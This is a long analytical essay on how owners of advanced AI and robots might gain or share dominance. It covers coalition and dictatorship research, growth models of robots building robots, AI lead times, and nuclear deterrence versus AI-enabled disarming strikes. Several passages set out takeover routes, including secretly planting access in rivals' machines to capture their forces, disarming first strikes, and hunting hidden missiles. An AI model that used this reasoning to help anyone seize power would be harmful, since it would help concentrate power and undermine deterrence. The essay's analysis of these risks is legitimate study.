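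An owner with 10 units of power would similarly be safer with fewer. If it destroyed enough machines to fall to 4.9 units, it could join the owners with 3 and 4 units in a self-enforcing coalition against the owner with 5. But its neighbours would have to believe that it wouldn't rebuild, and they would find that hard to believe if its factories could replace the machines in a month.

The weakest player does not always have the advantage. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral find that when players shoot in random order, the best shot is the most likely to win over the largest range of accuracies. With accuracies of 100, 50 and 30 per cent, for instance, he wins 43 per cent of the time. Extra players reduce his chances because they all aim at him.

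*Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* finds another exception. If the two better shots act before the worst one, they can both hold their fire and force the worst to shoot at one of them. The best shot then survives most often. This result depends on the firing order, and even with that order the two better shots may still shoot at each other, as they usually do.

As a model of robot owners, the truel is least realistic in its assumption that only the last survivor gets anything. In the version where the two better shots collude, the players get nothing if all three refuse to fire, even though they all survive. Owners who could live comfortably beside two neighbours would have much less reason to attack.

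### How a ruler escapes his allies' control

The owners discussed so far are separate rivals, but many oligarchies have a leader who governs with armed allies. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* shows how dangerous those allies are to the leader. He counts 303 dictators between 1946 and 2008 who lost power outside any constitutional process and whose manner of exit is clear. Insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

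No independent authority can enforce a deal between a ruler and his allies, so the allies deter him from taking more than his share by threatening to overthrow him. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that even a dictatorship's legislature or ruling party can protect a power-sharing deal only when the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

Allies are reluctant to carry out that threat over a small loss. Suppose they have half the regime's armed force and half its income of 100, and a rebellion would destroy a fifth of that income. At even odds, rebelling gives them an expected income of 40. If the ruler quietly takes a tenth of their force, they still have an income of 45, so accepting the loss seems better. But each such loss lowers their chance of winning a later rebellion. Under Hirshleifer's contest rule with m = 2, four losses of that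 size reduce it from 50 to about 16 per cent.

The allies would rebel at the start if they knew that the ruler meant to take everything, but they often can't tell what he intends, or even whether he has taken anything. In Svolik's account, even a little uncertainty about whether a rebellion would succeed makes the threat of one a weaker deterrent. Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy while the allies can still hold the ruler back, though imperfectly. A ruler who gets away with several power grabs can become an established autocrat, whom the allies can no longer threaten.

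Svolik thinks this rise to unchecked power is possible but rare, because each attempt to grab more power could provoke a successful rebellion. If a ruler needed five successful grabs and had a 70 per cent chance of surviving each, he would complete all five only 17 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, he would do so 59 per cent of the time. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all became established autocrats, and none lost power to his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion overthrew Saddam, and a popular uprising overthrew Qaddafi.

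Power can also shift a lot at once. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush to Personalize*, find that dictators rapidly increase their personal power after failed coups, which give them a motive and an opportunity. A failed attempt to restrain a ruler can therefore speed up the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

Some power-sharing arrangements last. Svolik argues that ruling councils with regular meetings and formal rules, such as China's Politburo Standing Committee, help because they make power grabs easier to see and reduce the risk that allies will rebel over a misunderstanding. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels are usually very durable. Long wars force rebel leaders to give their commanders real control over troops, and their shared history makes later deals more believable. A robot owner whose AI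 could direct every front might never need to hand over that control, and so might never have partners able to restrain the owner.

### Allies whose forces are robots

These theories concern human allies, so applying them to machines is partly guesswork. In one respect, obedient robots could make power-sharing more stable. A general planning a coup can't be sure that his officers will follow him. An owner with a loyal robot force would be more sure of the strength it could bring to a rebellion, so its threat to rebel would be more credible and could deter smaller power grabs by other owners.

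That advantage disappears if someone else can take over the robots. Among owners with 3, 4 and 5 units of force, any two forces outweigh the third, so an owner who captured one rival's whole force could immediately defeat the other. Even the weakest owner would have 7 units against 5 after hacking the owner with 4. The strongest would need to capture only slightly more than 1 unit to outweigh both rivals combined, so one successful intrusion could end an alliance that is safe from any open attack.

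If a hack could only switch machines off, the danger would be smaller and less evenly spread. The owner with strength 5 would gain by disabling either rival, and the owner with strength 4 would gain by disabling the strongest. The owner with strength 3 would gain nothing, because whichever rival it disabled, the remaining one would still be stronger.

A version of the truel shows how much capture helps the strong. Amengual and Toral turn the game into a contest of opinions, in which a successful shot converts an opponent instead of eliminating him. The convert then argues for his new opinion as persuasively as the person who converted him. With accuracies of 100, 80 and 50 per cent, the players' chances of winning change as follows:

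| Player's accuracy | Successful shot eliminates | Successful shot converts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29.0% | 38.6% |
| 80% | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| 50% | 36.2% | 23.4% |

Hacking could also remove the protection allies have when taking over their forces requires many separate steps. A ruler might spend years planting hidden access in his allies' systems without moving a single machine, then take command of all their forces in one day. Allies who suspected this might attack early or refuse to join alliances at all. An ally whose machines the enemy could commandeer in battle might also weaken its coalition, although pillage games assume that adding a member never does.

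Copying software could have the opposite effect to seizing machines. Suppose one owner has 8 units of power only because better software makes its 5 units of machines 60 per cent more effective. Its rivals have 3 and 4, so it can rule alone. If both rivals copy the software, their power rises to 4.8 and 6.4, which restores the old proportions of 3 to 4 to 5 and makes the alliance stable again. Copying software would help rivals less if the leader's advantage came from its factories.

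### When several owners can last

In these models, both stable oligarchies and single rulers are possible. An oligarchy can last if no owner is stronger than the others combined, no smaller group can safely turn on the rest, and nobody can secretly take over another's machines. Allies also need to notice a power grab while they are still strong enough to reverse it. A single ruler becomes much more likely if only two unequal owners remain, or if one owner can grow or capture forces faster than the others can respond.

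Even a self-enforcing alliance offers little protection against uneven growth. If the 5 grew 10 per cent a year faster than its partners, it would be stronger than both of them combined in its fourth year. The 3 and the 4 could remove it before then, but the 4 could then overpower the 3, so the 3 might prefer to wait and hope that the growth stopped.

The 3 and the 4 might avoid this problem by dividing the 5's machines so that each ended up with 6 units, since neither could then remove the other. But the 4 would have to let the 3 take more than half of the captured machines, and the 4 would remain the stronger partner until it handed them over.

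## How a lead in AI and robots could become military dominance

An owner that grows faster than everyone else can eventually become too strong for even an alliance of all its rivals to stop. It could use such a lead to take control of them by outproducing them until resistance was hopeless, destroying their forces in an attack, or breaking into their computer systems and taking command of their machines.

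Outproducing rivals takes factories, raw materials and years of uninterrupted growth. Disarming them takes weapons that can destroy almost everything they could hit back with. Capturing their systems takes much less hardware, because it depends mainly on skill at breaking into software, which AI could supply. A lead of a few months might therefore be too short to outproduce a rival but long enough for a cyber attack.

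### How fast robots could build robots

The argument that a leader in AI and robots could outproduce everyone else rests on an "industrial explosion", Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 term for accelerating growth in physical production once robots can build robots. Today, the supply of human workers limits how many factories can operate. If robots could staff factories, the factories' output could be used to build more factories and more robots.

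*When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, divides this transformation into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines build things atom by atom.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast the robots could multiply. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium, and adds the robots and chips that would replace workers. He then uses John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which a whole economy can expand. Growth is fastest when all the industries expand at the same rate, because extra steel is useless without machines to shape it.

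Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people instead of new capacity, doubling would take 20 months. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the doubling time, because they are a small part of total output. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks.

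These figures describe an economy that robots already run. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. He assumes that AI able to do all remote office work could operate machinery just as well, which nobody has yet shown.

In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson also expects physical capital to double about once a year at first, and considers doubling times of a few weeks plausible once technology approaches its limits. But Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do, to speed up growth much.

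### What a head start is worth

Suppose two owners' output grows along the same path, but one owner starts a time L earlier. If output doubles every T, the leader produces 2^(L/T) times as much as the follower.

| Head start | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |
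| 4 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 5 times | 128 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 4 times | 256 times | 17 million times |

Under steady growth, the ratio of the leader's robots to the follower's never changes, because both totals double in the same time. If the leader has 141,000 robots, the follower has 100,000 and both totals double every year, they will have about 144 million and 102 million after ten years. The gap grows from 41,000 robots to 42 million, but the leader is still only 1.4 times as strong.

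The leader pulls further ahead only if growth itself speeds up. In Forethought's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so its output after t years is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is its starting output, and k measures how much size adds to growth. Suppose one country starts with 2 units of output and another with 1, and k is 0.1, so that they grow at first by 20 and 10 per cent a year. The larger country has 2.7 times the smaller one's output after two years, 6 times after four years and 51 times after 4.9 years. At five years the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so no real economy could follow this path for long. But a few years of such growth would turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one.

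AI research could speed up in a similar way, because better AI can do more of the research. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the key question is whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, would at least double the quality of the algorithms. Existing estimates leave the answer uncertain but give a good chance that it would.

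Suppose that each doubling of total research makes algorithms four times as good, and that algorithms twice as good do research twice as fast. If the first doubling in quality takes six months, the next takes about four and the third takes three. A laboratory six months behind on the same path would fall from half the leader's quality to about a twelfth within a year. If each doubling of research improved quality only 1.4 times, each doubling in quality would take longer than the last, and the follower would rise from half to three quarters of the leader's quality in the same year.

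*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that faster research would bring the largest gains in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. A laboratory could therefore be far ahead in software and still be held back by the time physical construction takes.

A lead in output also disappears if both owners eventually stop growing at the same limit. An owner that started six months behind will reach that limit six months after the leader, so even a leader with 64 times its rival's output would have only a short time to use that advantage.

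### Outgrowing everyone without a war

Forethought's essay argues that one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. If economies grow faster as they get larger, the largest could end up producing over 99 per cent of world output.

Trade raises the share of world output that a country needs to start with. The United States produces about a quarter, and if the other three quarters traded with one another, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half, which the United States and its allies together already have. According to the essay, AI could bring the United States alone above half, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of everyone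 else's combined. An eightfold rise in that ratio would give the United States about 73 per cent of the total, close to the essay's figure of about 70 per cent.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt even the leader's economy. The essay argues that a leader whose economy was doubling every year or faster might accept a few weeks or months of slower growth in exchange for permanent dominance. The leader could also threaten to stop trading and then agree to deals that preserved its lead.

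Members of a winning bloc would have reason to fear each other. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Acemoglu and colleagues solved this problem for coalitions. If economic size worked like power in their model, a group of 51 would be unstable but a group of 63 would hold together. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might also keep a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions or companies from breaking away.

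The essay also considers whether one company could come to own more than half of the world's productive equipment and buildings, which are worth about $400 trillion. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Starting with $1 trillion and doubling every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, the same growth would take nine years, during which a rival could develop equally good AI or a government could step in. Forethought considers such a takeover plausible but unlikely.

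This route is most vulnerable while the leader waits for its economy to outgrow those of its rivals. Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses, but a country that expected to shrink to 1 per cent of world output would have a very strong reason to attack while it still could. The leader also has to turn its output into weapons, or persuade others that it could, because a rival whose share of world output has become tiny still has the missiles it built earlier.

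A leader could make its advantage last longer by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest could keep growing long after its rivals had to stop. It's unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources, especially if others saw what it was doing.

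### How long leads in AI have lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into an index of AI capability. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

That count understates how long companies led, because it includes any increase in the score as a change of leader, even between two models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. An undated chart by Globaia, based on the same index, shows 12 changes of leader between laboratories.

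Open models, which anyone can download, are also close behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI puts the best of them four months behind on average between January and May 2026, counting an open model as having caught up if the older leader isn't significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the gap would be six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which is about seven months' progress, since Epoch AI finds the top score rising by 14 points a year.

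Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also puts open models about seven months behind on a test closer to what robots need, in which models answer questions about photographs of partly built furniture.

At the growth rates Binder calculates, these gaps are too short to make anyone dominant. If output doubles every year, a seven-month lead gives the leader 1.5 times its rival's output. Output would have to double about every two months for the same lead to give it ten times as much. The top score has also risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no sign yet of the acceleration that would let a leader pull away.

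The true gaps could be larger, however. Epoch AI warns that companies sometimes keep their best models private and that open models tend to do worse on tests that aren't public. The index covers only software, and no comparable record exists of how far one owner leads another in robots that can do useful work.

### Bottlenecks, slow adoption and copying

Robots spread more slowly than software because each one has to be built. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly production could grow if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. A new factory could take as little as six to nine months to build in China but more than two years in most Western countries. A humanoid robot also needs 20 to 40 precision gear units called reducers, and the world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they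 think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but that exceeding 15 million would take unusually good luck.

Such delays could cancel a lead in AI. Suppose an American owner develops AI that can run robots, and a Chinese rival does the same seven months later. If the American owner then needs 24 months to build a factory and the rival needs nine, the rival's factory opens eight months earlier. The American owner could avoid this by converting a car plant, which takes six to ten months. Forethought's podcast discusses whether an authoritarian country could achieve industrial dominance despite losing the race to AGI.

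Weapons may be easier to scale up than robot workers. Drones need few precision gears, and Ukraine's manufacturers, which started in small workshops, raised output to more than 2 million a year. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030. After the United States mobilised in the Second World War, its output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months without any robots. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with huge government spending.

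Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter after the early waves of production. Binder responds to the bottleneck argument more directly. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it until production had grown twentyfold, and by then AI could probably do that task too.

That reply is weaker for inputs that one supplier controls. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage of the market and adding up the results, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, roughly the score of a market split equally among nine companies. Packaging of advanced chips scores 8,100 because one company does about 90 per cent of it, and production of the metal gallium scores about 9,800 because nearly all of it takes place in one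 country. Having the best AI model therefore gives an owner no control over the inputs it most needs. Higher prices for these inputs would hardly affect an owner, but a supplier that refused to sell could stop production.

Akimitsu also finds that this concentration is mostly man-made. Mineral deposits are more widely spread than refineries, so an owner with enough money and time could build its own refinery. But a leader that is only seven months ahead can't spend three years building one without risking its lead.

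Slow adoption could also delay an industrial explosion, since new technologies often take decades to spread. Binder argues that the delay would be a few years at worst, which matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He is right that the explosion would still happen, but a few years would greatly affect which country came out ahead. If output doubles every year, a country that takes two years longer than its rival to let robots into its factories ends up with a quarter of the rival's output, even if both had the same AI on the same day. Binder relies on the same kind of gap when he argues that bans on robots would fail, because whichever country allowed them would soon be far richer. In an interview with Forethought, he also discussed why competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slower growth.

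The strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest is that others can buy, steal or imitate the discoveries that the leader has to make for itself. By SemiAnalysis's scores, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. Rivals can train their own AI on the answers a leader's AI gives to customers, and can take apart any robot they manage to buy.

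Forethought's essay predicts a lot of copying by default, because AI is most profitable when people use it. American companies would compete to sell AI to German factories, the AI would show German workers how to build robots, and most of the new robots would then be outside the United States. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. It might do this with its allies, by extending existing export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power could block sales more easily, with obedient AI to run the government and economy.

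Secrets might also become easier to protect. If AI systems did all the research, few people would know enough to leak anything or be worth bribing. The leader could use its better AI to defend its computers. But this would protect only the research methods, since an enemy could still learn how a robot was built by studying one on a foreign battlefield.

### Disarming rivals by force

An owner could attack instead of waiting for decades of growth or for rivals to catch up. It would need to find its rivals' forces, hit nearly all of them before they could respond, and stop any that survived from doing serious damage.

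Even a modest lead might win a battle. Under Lanchester's square law, an owner with 1.3 times as many machines as an equally well-equipped enemy would destroy the entire enemy force and keep almost two thirds of its own. If output doubled every year, a four-month lead would provide about that advantage. But winning a battle wouldn't necessarily disarm the rival, and a few surviving weapons could still destroy the winner's cities or factories.

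An attack meant to destroy all of a rival's launch sites would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the rival has 1,000 separate sites and the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, ten would survive. To have a 90 per cent chance that none survived, the attacker would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each site. It couldn't rehearse against the real targets, so it would have to trust its own estimate of that chance.

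Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name two conditions that superintelligent AI must meet to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It would have to increase military power extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with a gradual increase. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons.

If the advantage became obvious before it was complete, rivals could sabotage or bomb the data centres and chip factories it depended on. Katzke and Futerman think a developer could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, knew nothing of the project or thought they could win the race themselves. Rivals would probably notice any project large enough to succeed. Their paper assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and works out the consequences, so it isn't evidence that such an advantage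 is possible.

### Taking over rivals' machines

An owner could also try to capture its rivals' robots through their software. It would need to find a weakness shared by many machines, take control of them, and keep control while the rivals tried to regain it. The attack could be over before anyone outside noticed, and the attacker could end up with more machines than it started with.

Capturing a rival's machines shifts the balance of forces faster than destroying them. Suppose two owners have 100 machines each. If one disables a third of the other's machines, it has 1.5 times as many working machines as its rival, the same lead as a seven-month head start would give if output doubled every year. If it captures that third instead, it has 133 machines to its rival's 67, a two-to-one lead that would otherwise take a year's head start.

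A lead in AI could also turn into a lead in hacking much faster than into a lead in production, because hacking doesn't require new factories. Binder reports that the US government put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under temporary export controls days after its release because its hacking abilities were so strong. But rivals' AI isn't far behind in general ability. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV in 2026, found that two Chinese open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

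Rivals can make their forces much harder to capture by dividing them among several unrelated control systems. If one system runs the whole force and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into it, the owner has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. If five unrelated systems each run a fifth of the force, and each has the same chance of a break-in, the owner has about a 6 per cent chance of losing more than half. Splitting the force costs money and makes it harder to coordinate. Owners can also build machines that accept certain orders only from someone physically present, or that shut down when they lose contact with their commander.

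A cyber attacker may not know whether the attack will work until it tries. A routine update may have removed a weakness that existed last month, and a failed attempt would warn the rival and perhaps start a war. An attack that captured every factory robot but missed the rival's missiles could leave the attacker worse off. A cyber attack is therefore more dangerous when combined with a military strike, because it then only has to delay the rival's response until the strike is over.

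### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That four-year lead was far longer than any measured lead in AI, yet the United States didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

Some people wanted the United States to use its early lead in atomic weapons to stop rivals from building their own. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, argued that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman never adopted such a policy, and NSC 68, a secret government strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive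 war.

One reason was that a war might not have achieved its aim. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. Even in 1950, when the country had many more, NSC 68 judged that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that their armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The monopoly wasn't much use as a threat, either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

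This reason would also apply to an owner with 1.4 times as many robots as its rival, but much less to one with 64 times as many. It would still apply if the rival could destroy something the owner valued, as the Soviet army could have done in Western Europe. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and occupying the Soviet Union would have required a huge army of people who had just come home from a war. This shortage of soldiers would matter less to a robot owner, who could send machines to occupy a defeated country.

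There were also moral objections to preventive war. NSC 68 warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. A robot owner might share that view, and an elected one would have to consider voters who did. But an owner that no longer needed voters or soldiers could ignore other people's objections.

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, using a design that spies had helped it copy closely from the American bomb. An owner that overestimated its lead might likewise put off an attack until it was too late. If it knew its rivals were only four months behind, it would have to decide much sooner, with less time to find out whether an attack would work.

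## Deterrence and agreements between rivals

The Soviet bomb test of 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, but it did not yet make an American attack suicidal. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, dates mutual assured destruction (MAD) from the late 1950s. MAD depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. The number of missiles that would survive an attack, such as those the enemy can't find, therefore matters more than the total.

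Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write on AI and national security, argue in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what a richer country can demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States can't force either country to give way on any issue over which that country would risk nuclear war. If that remains true, an owner of robotic labour could outproduce every rival and still be unable to give them orders.

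### Four conditions for deterrence

A simple rule shows what a threat to retaliate depends on. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker V. The victim's forces survive it with chance s, the victim identifies the right attacker with chance a, and retaliation then does damage D. Attacking pays only if:

V > s × a × D

If retaliation would make an attacker lose 20 times what it hoped to gain, a 5 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* summarises the view of optimists, who think that even a vulnerable nuclear arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

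States keep s high by hiding their weapons, protecting them or having several kinds. The United States has missiles in silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks. A robot owner could scatter machines among thousands of warehouses, but the machines would have to stay under the owner's control as well as intact, because the attacker might use any hacked machines that survived.

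If the robots obey one person, a rival may be able to disarm them by killing that person. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. An owner could similarly program robots to retaliate for the owner's death. Rivals would have good reason to believe the threat, since the robots would carry it out even if revenge no longer served a purpose. But a faulty sensor could start a war by accident.

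A missile that leaves a visible track is easy to attribute, but Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's communications and coding style. This hardly matters with only two rivals, but if there are ten owners, a victim has nine suspects. If its forces have a 50 per cent chance of surviving and it has a 20 per cent chance of naming the right attacker, the damage it threatens must be more than ten times the prize to deter an attack. An owner could also start a war between two others by attacking one while imitating the other.

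More owners also create more chances for an accidental war. Ten owners form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 1 per cent chance of an accidental war each year, the yearly chance of at least one would be 1 per cent with two owners, 10 per cent with five and 36 per cent with ten.

Nuclear threats work on leaders who want their cities to survive, whether they care about the people or only need them. An owner who needed neither workers nor soldiers might accept the loss of a city. Rivals would then have to threaten something else, such as the owner's life, family or factories.

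Private owners without territory could be especially hard to deter. If such an owner could lose only twice the value of the prize, deterrence would require a more than 50 per cent chance of effective retaliation, compared with more than 5 per cent for a rival that could lose twenty times the prize. The owner's factories would also be in some country, so a rival who bombed them would be attacking that country too. But the host government would have power over the owner, because it could seize the machines without a war as long as its forces were stronger than the owner's.

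Nuclear weapons are also little use to a government against an owner inside its own borders, since it can't credibly threaten to bomb its own capital.

### Whether AI could find hidden nuclear weapons

To become a single world sovereign, an owner would have to disarm the nuclear states, persuade them to submit, or take them over from inside.

Before the recent advances in AI, Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. In an abstract of the same work, Lieber wrote that more accurate weapons had undercut concrete silos and better remote sensing had undercut concealment. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters, includes the objection that this argument had no valid technical basis when applied to American missile submarines.

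Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the whole arsenal at once, cutting the links between leaders and their weapons, and shooting down the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. The oceans are large, seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so hard to hear over the background noise that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

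An attacker has to find every submarine, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. As with launch sites on land, an attacker with a high chance of finding each one might still miss a few. But a new kind of sensor that exposed one submarine might expose them all, so a sudden breakthrough would be more dangerous than steady improvement.

Truck-mounted missiles are easier to find, and AI is well suited to picking out a known vehicle in a mass of satellite images. AI could also shrink the area that an attacker has to bomb. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, faster trucks and decoys. If a state with 100 launchers built nine convincing decoys for each, the attacker would have 1,000 vehicles to destroy.

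Missile defence has less than half an hour to work, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Attackers could also avoid missile defences by using underwater drones or smuggling a bomb into a port.

Defences are more useful when combined with a first strike. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear weapons. If an attack destroys 90 per cent of them, 30 are left, and if defences stop 80 per cent of those, six get through. If the attack destroys 99 per cent, the average number that get through falls to 0.6, but there is still about a 45 per cent chance that at least one does.

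Strategists disagree about whether such an improvement matters. Some think a leader who expects to lose even a few cities won't attack, so anything short of near-certain success is useless. Others, whose view has long guided American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think a state that could limit its losses could make more credible threats. The second view seems more realistic for a robot owner with no attachment to those cities.

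Pimpale thinks nuclear deterrence has survived because disarming a rival costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender can't keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the other side had no such AI, the other side couldn't keep up by building more missiles. He imagines large constellations of radar and laser satellites to track submarines, with tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He thinks this might reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral barrier to launching one.

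Pimpale's own figures give some reason to doubt this forecast. He predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but that would only bring the interceptor's price level with the missile's. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up between half and two thirds of spending. Even if AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching the rockets by two thirds or more. But Pimpale shows that some components are overpriced. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can sell for over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. He also leaves robots out of his forecast, and an owner whose factories ran without people could cut the remaining costs much further.

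Timing is probably more important. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI improves a state's ability to attack with how fast its rivals adapt. If rivals fall behind, their weapons are vulnerable until they catch up. Soviet submarines were partly vulnerable in this way from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking them because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps around Iceland to reach the Atlantic. Rivals would notice an ocean full of new sensors and have years to respond, but they might not notice software that found their submarines in data the attacker already had.

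Even then, a leader would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because of a computer's answer that nobody could test in advance. So a large lead in AI probably wouldn't be enough to disarm a major nuclear power that had time to respond, though a sudden, secret lead combined with cheap robotic production might be.

Fear of such a breakthrough would be dangerous even if the breakthrough never came. States might move their missiles more often, rely on launching at the first warning, or let junior officers decide when to fire. Each step makes a second strike more certain but an accident more likely.

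### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

A state that expected to lose its deterrent could instead try to stop the AI project that threatened it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, and they think the prospect of sabotage could deter such bids.

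The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without people. The response would begin with covert measures, such as degrading the rival's training runs. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down after each step.

Under MAD, states threaten to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM they try to stop a rival from gaining the advantage in the first place. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They say it doesn't require attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who the saboteur is. They think advanced AI projects are easy targets at present because large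 data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping advanced AI altogether, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. A rival could therefore come close to the red line unintentionally by developing an ordinary commercial product. Inspections would help, but MIRI thinks the proposal is circular on this point, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but can get them only by making that threat.

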